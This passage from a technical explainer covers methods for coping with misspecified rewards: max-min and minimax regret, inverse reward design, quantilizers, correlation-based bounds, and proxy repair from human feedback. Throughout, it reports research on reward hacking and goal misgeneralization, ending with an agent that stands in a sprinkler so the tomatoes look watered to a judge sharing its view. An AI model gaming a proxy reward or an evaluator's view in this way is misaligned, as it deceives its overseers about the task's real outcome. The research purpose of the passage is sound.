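Backward induction can solve the max-min problem if the set of candidates is rectangular, meaning that the worst-case reward in one state does not restrict the worst-case reward in another. In the climate example, the lowest reward, 2, is the worst case at every step, so solving the problem with that reward is enough.

Without rectangularity, one can work with the visit frequencies f(s, a), because the expected total is linear in them and the frequencies that policies can produce are the solutions of a few linear equations and inequalities. For a finite list of candidates r₁, …, r_K, Grand-Clément therefore finds a max-min policy with a linear program:

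maximise t, subject to Σ f(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) ≥ t for every candidate i.

The program also works for infinitely many candidates if linear inequalities describe the set. The resulting policy may have to randomise, as with an s-rectangular set of transition functions.

The program assumes that the decision maker never sees the rewards. Seeing them can raise the guarantee, as remembering past results did for an unknown p, but not if the set contains every mixture of its members.

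Minimax regret needs only a small change to the linear program when the list is finite. Backward induction gives the best achievable score vᵢ under each candidate, and the program then minimises t subject to Σ f(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) ≥ vᵢ − t. But backward induction cannot find the minimax-regret policy, as the climate example shows. When only the last step remains and the state is Good, choosing High with probability 9/16 minimises the largest regret. If the decision maker uses this rule after choosing Low twice, the largest regret of the whole sequence is 2.44, compared with 1.656 for choosing High for certain. The two Low choices have already added a lot of regret in the case where High is worth 6, so the last step should favour that case, but backward induction sets the last step without accounting for regret from earlier steps.

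With infinitely many candidates, minimax regret also becomes harder to compute. Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that the problem is NP-hard in general. The best achievable score is a convex function of the reward because it is a maximum over policies. The largest regret therefore lies at a corner of the candidate set, and a set with twenty uncertain rewards, each between two limits, has 1,048,576 corners. In 2009, Regan and Boutilier used minimax regret to decide which questions about the reward to ask a user, since an answer that shrinks the set can lower the largest regret.

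Uncertainty about rewards and transitions together is even harder to handle. Grand-Clément shows that if rewards depend on the next state, computing the worst-case score of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, even when the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular. A modeller who is unsure of both the tipping probability and the reward for High therefore cannot always combine the two methods.

Minimax regret can also help when the training reward is correct but a program may learn the wrong goal from it. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching its charger, and the charger is beside the door in 999 of 1,000 training rooms. A robot that always goes to the door earns 0.999 on average, which is almost optimal, but its regret in the remaining room is 1. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that nearly maximising average reward permits such a mistake, while nearly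 minimising the largest regret rules it out. The result holds only if training includes situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour. If the charger were beside the door in all 1,000 rooms, a robot pursuing either goal would have zero regret.

### A probability distribution over rewards

A decision maker who can say how likely each candidate is may want to maximise the expected total over both the events and the candidates. If nobody learns more about the reward along the way, this is the same as optimising the mean reward. With probabilities pᵢ,

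Σ pᵢ [ Σ f(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) ] = Σ f(s, a) [ Σ pᵢ rᵢ(s, a) ].

If 2, 4 and 6 are equally likely, the decision maker should therefore act as if High in Good were certainly worth 4, and choose Low, Low, High. The spread of the distribution has no effect, so values of 0, 4 and 8 would lead to the same choice.

The spread matters once the decision maker can learn. If they will find out the true value before the last step, they can choose Low twice and then pick the better action, for an expected total of 9.67 instead of 9.2. Finding out before the first step raises the expected total to 10.22. When learning is possible, the belief about the reward becomes part of the state, as with any other hidden quantity.

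The probabilities have to come from somewhere. **Inverse reward design**, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the proxy as evidence about what its designer wants. It assumes that the designer had a particular setting in mind and tended to pick a proxy that works well there. The probability that a designer with true reward r writes the proxy q is proportional to

e^(β × true score, in that setting, of the behaviour that q produces),

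where β expresses how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over true rewards.

For example, suppose a very reliable designer wrote 6 for High while thinking of a single step in a world that never tips. The proxy then produces High, which is good behaviour if High is truly worth 4 or 6, because Low is worth 3, but not if High is worth 2. The proxy therefore rules out 2 but does not distinguish 4 from 6. If these were equally likely beforehand, the mean is now 5, and the optimal sequence for the mean is High throughout, the same as if the decision maker had taken the proxy literally. The inference makes a difference only with a more cautious criterion, such as max-min over the two remaining candidates, which gives Low, Low, High. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise combined the inferred distribution with risk-averse planning.

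The method fails if the designer's proxy was bad even in the setting the designer had in mind. In the example, the inference would exclude the true value of 2, and being cautious about 4 and 6 would not recover it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that inverse reward design assumes the proxy leads to nearly optimal behaviour, and that this assumption does not hold in their test problems. They add that people may find it hard to state a prior over reward functions, and that methods for learning one may be brittle.

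### Staying close to a trusted policy

A **quantilizer** (Taylor, 2016) uses the proxy reward only to choose among actions that a base policy might take anyway. It ranks these actions by proxy reward, keeps the best ones that together have probability q under the base policy, and samples from them in proportion to their probabilities under that policy.

The quantilizer makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy. If the base policy has an expected loss of C from a harm, the quantilizer's expected loss from that harm is therefore at most C/q. The proof requires no assumption about how the proxy relates to the harm. Suppose an accident causes a loss of 1,000 and happens in one in a million cases under the base policy, so C = 0.001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected loss from accidents is at most 0.1.

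In the earlier example, one of the 1,000 actions is misleading, and the correct rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Choosing at random earns about 0.5 on average, and maximising the proxy earns 0. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random among the 100 actions with the highest proxy rewards. It takes the misleading action with probability 0.01 and earns about 0.94 on average.

The bound limits harm but does not guarantee any benefit, and it depends on how safe the base policy is. If accidents happen once in a thousand cases under the base policy rather than once in a million, the limit in the earlier calculation rises from 0.1 to 100. Quantilizing each step separately also weakens the bound, because a harmful course of events can become 1/q times as likely at every step. With q = 0.1 and three steps, it can become up to 1,000 times as likely. Quantilizing whole policy sequences instead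 limits the factor to 10.

### When the proxy correlates with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues assume more about the proxy and can therefore guarantee an improvement in some cases. They assume, as in their definition of a proxy, that it has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the base policy. Let b(s, a) and f(s, a) be the shares of time, with later steps discounted, that the base policy and a new policy spend on each state-action pair. The **chi-squared divergence**

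χ² = Σ f(s, a)² / b(s, a) − 1

measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy, and it is 0 if the shares are equal. Let G be the new policy's gain in average proxy reward, and T its gain in average true reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

T ≥ [ G − √((1 − r²) χ²) ] / r.

The new policy must not do anything that the base policy never does. For such actions the correlation gives no information.

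Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply max-min to the same assumption. Their candidate set contains every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy, and they calculate the worst of these exactly:

T ≥ rG − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − G²).

This follows from splitting the standardised true reward into r times the proxy and √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. An adversary controls only the remainder. The new policy's departure from the base policy has a total size of χ², of which G² lies in the direction of the proxy, so the adversary can exploit only χ² − G².

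In the example with 1,000 actions, r is about 0.65. The next table shows the change in true reward compared with choosing at random.

| New policy | Actual change | Guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues | Guarantee of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the highest proxy reward | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.50 |
| quantilizer with q = 0.1 | +0.44 | −0.44 | −0.35 |
| choose in proportion to the proxy reward | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.15 |

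Only the last policy provably improves on random choice. The quantilizer actually does much better, but it could do worse than the base policy under another true reward with the same correlation.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which some policy is better than the base policy under both rewards, but their bound is not positive for any policy. In these problems, maximising the bound guarantees a policy no worse than the base policy but does not prove that it is better.

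For problems with several steps, the penalty has to apply to visits and not just to action probabilities, because small changes in behaviour can add up. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty and report these median true scores over five runs:

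| Task | Base policy | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,290 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −74,800 | −47,600 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.94 | same method |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

All these scores are far better than those from training on the proxy without a penalty. However, the table uses the penalty strength that gave each method its best true reward. Liu and colleagues object that nobody could choose the penalty strength this way in practice. They chose r by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case score, which gave values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. This avoids using the true reward, but it doesn't show that the chosen r is correct. They acknowledge that no principled method for choosing r exists yet.

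In experiments by Liu and colleagues, max-min training gave better worst-case scores than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. Some trained policies still did things the reference policy never does. The worst case has no limit there, so the worst-case scores leave those runs out. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when the features were right but lost its advantage when the true reward depended on other features, such as the political cost of a lockdown.

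### Repairing the proxy with feedback

The methods so far take the proxy as it is. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to correct it by asking people which of two courses of events they prefer. Each round has three parts:

1. A program trains a policy on the current proxy.
2. People compare courses of events from this policy with courses of events from a reference policy.
3. The program learns a correction, adds it to the original proxy, and begins the next round.

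If the proxy ranks a pair of courses differently from people, one could raise the reward of the course people prefer or lower that of the other. The method favours lowering, because optimisation exploits overstated rewards. It is also designed to leave the proxy unchanged where it already matches people's rankings.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four options and the reference policy always takes D:

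| Option | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

The program first picks A. People prefer D to A, so the program lowers the proxy reward of A below that of D and then picks B. People prefer B to D, which agrees with the proxy, so nothing more changes. The first comparison raises the true reward from 0 to 2, but the program never picks C, which is better. If the true rewards of B and C were swapped, the same comparison would have led to the optimum.

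Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a regret bound for a version that sometimes compares other policies on purpose, to learn about options such as C. Its total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on total regret is only about ten times as large, so the average regret per round approaches zero. They assume that the true total is a weighted sum of known features, and that people prefer a course with total R₁ to one with total R₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^(R₂ − R₁)). If one course's total is higher by 1, for example, people choose it 73% of the time. The bound does not apply if people's answers follow some other pattern, such as a shared bias.

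The experiments used the simpler version without this exploration, because the complete one is too hard to compute for large problems. The regret bound does not cover the simpler version. By another theorem, once the simpler version's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. That theorem requires error-free answers based on how much each course loses compared with optimal behaviour, an assumption that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call strong in their setting. In the experiments, a computer generated the answers at random from the true totals, so they contained errors. The results are evidence that the method works on these problems, but no theorem guarantees them.

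The tests covered traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin and a harder layout of the tomato grid. Each round used between 361 and 6,241 comparisons, which would be expensive to collect from experts. With that many comparisons, the repaired proxies produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four tasks and were at least as good as those from every competing method. Optimising the repaired insulin reward for longer eventually made the results worse, so a program could still exploit this proxy.

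These tasks come from a collection made to study reward hacking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked that optimising the original proxies still failed in their shorter training runs. In the tomato grid, they started from random policies because the failure did not occur otherwise. The tests therefore show how severe a failure the method can repair, but not how often proxies fail.

### Has the assumption only moved?

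One can object that none of these methods removes the need to know what people want. The modeller no longer has to write the true reward, but has to supply a list that contains it, a prior that gives it enough weight, a safe base policy, or a correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly complain that adding constraints to a reward "simply shifts the difficulty" to choosing the constraints and their weights.

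The objection is correct, but the new assumption can be easier to satisfy. Instead of specifying one reward function that is nearly right, the modeller only needs a list that includes the right one, and can add to the list when in doubt. The resulting policy is cautious, however. In the climate example, max-min gives up 3.456 if High is truly worth 6. Similarly, for a policy that raises the proxy reward, the guarantee of Liu and colleagues gets weaker as r falls, so someone who is unsure about r can use a low value.

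Another advantage of a base policy is that people can observe what it does. If it has handled 3,000 independent cases without an accident, we can be 95% confident that it causes accidents in fewer than one case in 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then causes them in fewer than one in 100. A policy that nobody has used has no comparable record. The base policy's record is evidence only about conditions like those of the 3,000 cases, and ruling out rarer accidents takes far more cases.

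The correlation is much harder to check, because the errors that matter most are rare under the base policy. In the example with 1,000 actions, a sample of 100 random choices misses the misleading action about nine times in ten, and the correlation in a sample that misses it is exactly 1. Someone who cautiously assumed a correlation of 0.95 would still calculate that taking the action with the highest proxy reward is guaranteed to gain about 4.3. Taking it actually loses 0.5, and no action has a true reward above 1.

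Feedback relies on people recognising a bad course of events when they see one, which is often easier than foreseeing it. Anyone can tell that cars stopped on a slip road are not getting to work. But in the tomato grid, an agent standing in the sprinkler sees all the tomatoes as watered when they are not. A person who judged by the same view would prefer the policy that keeps the agent there, and more comparisons would only confirm the mistake.
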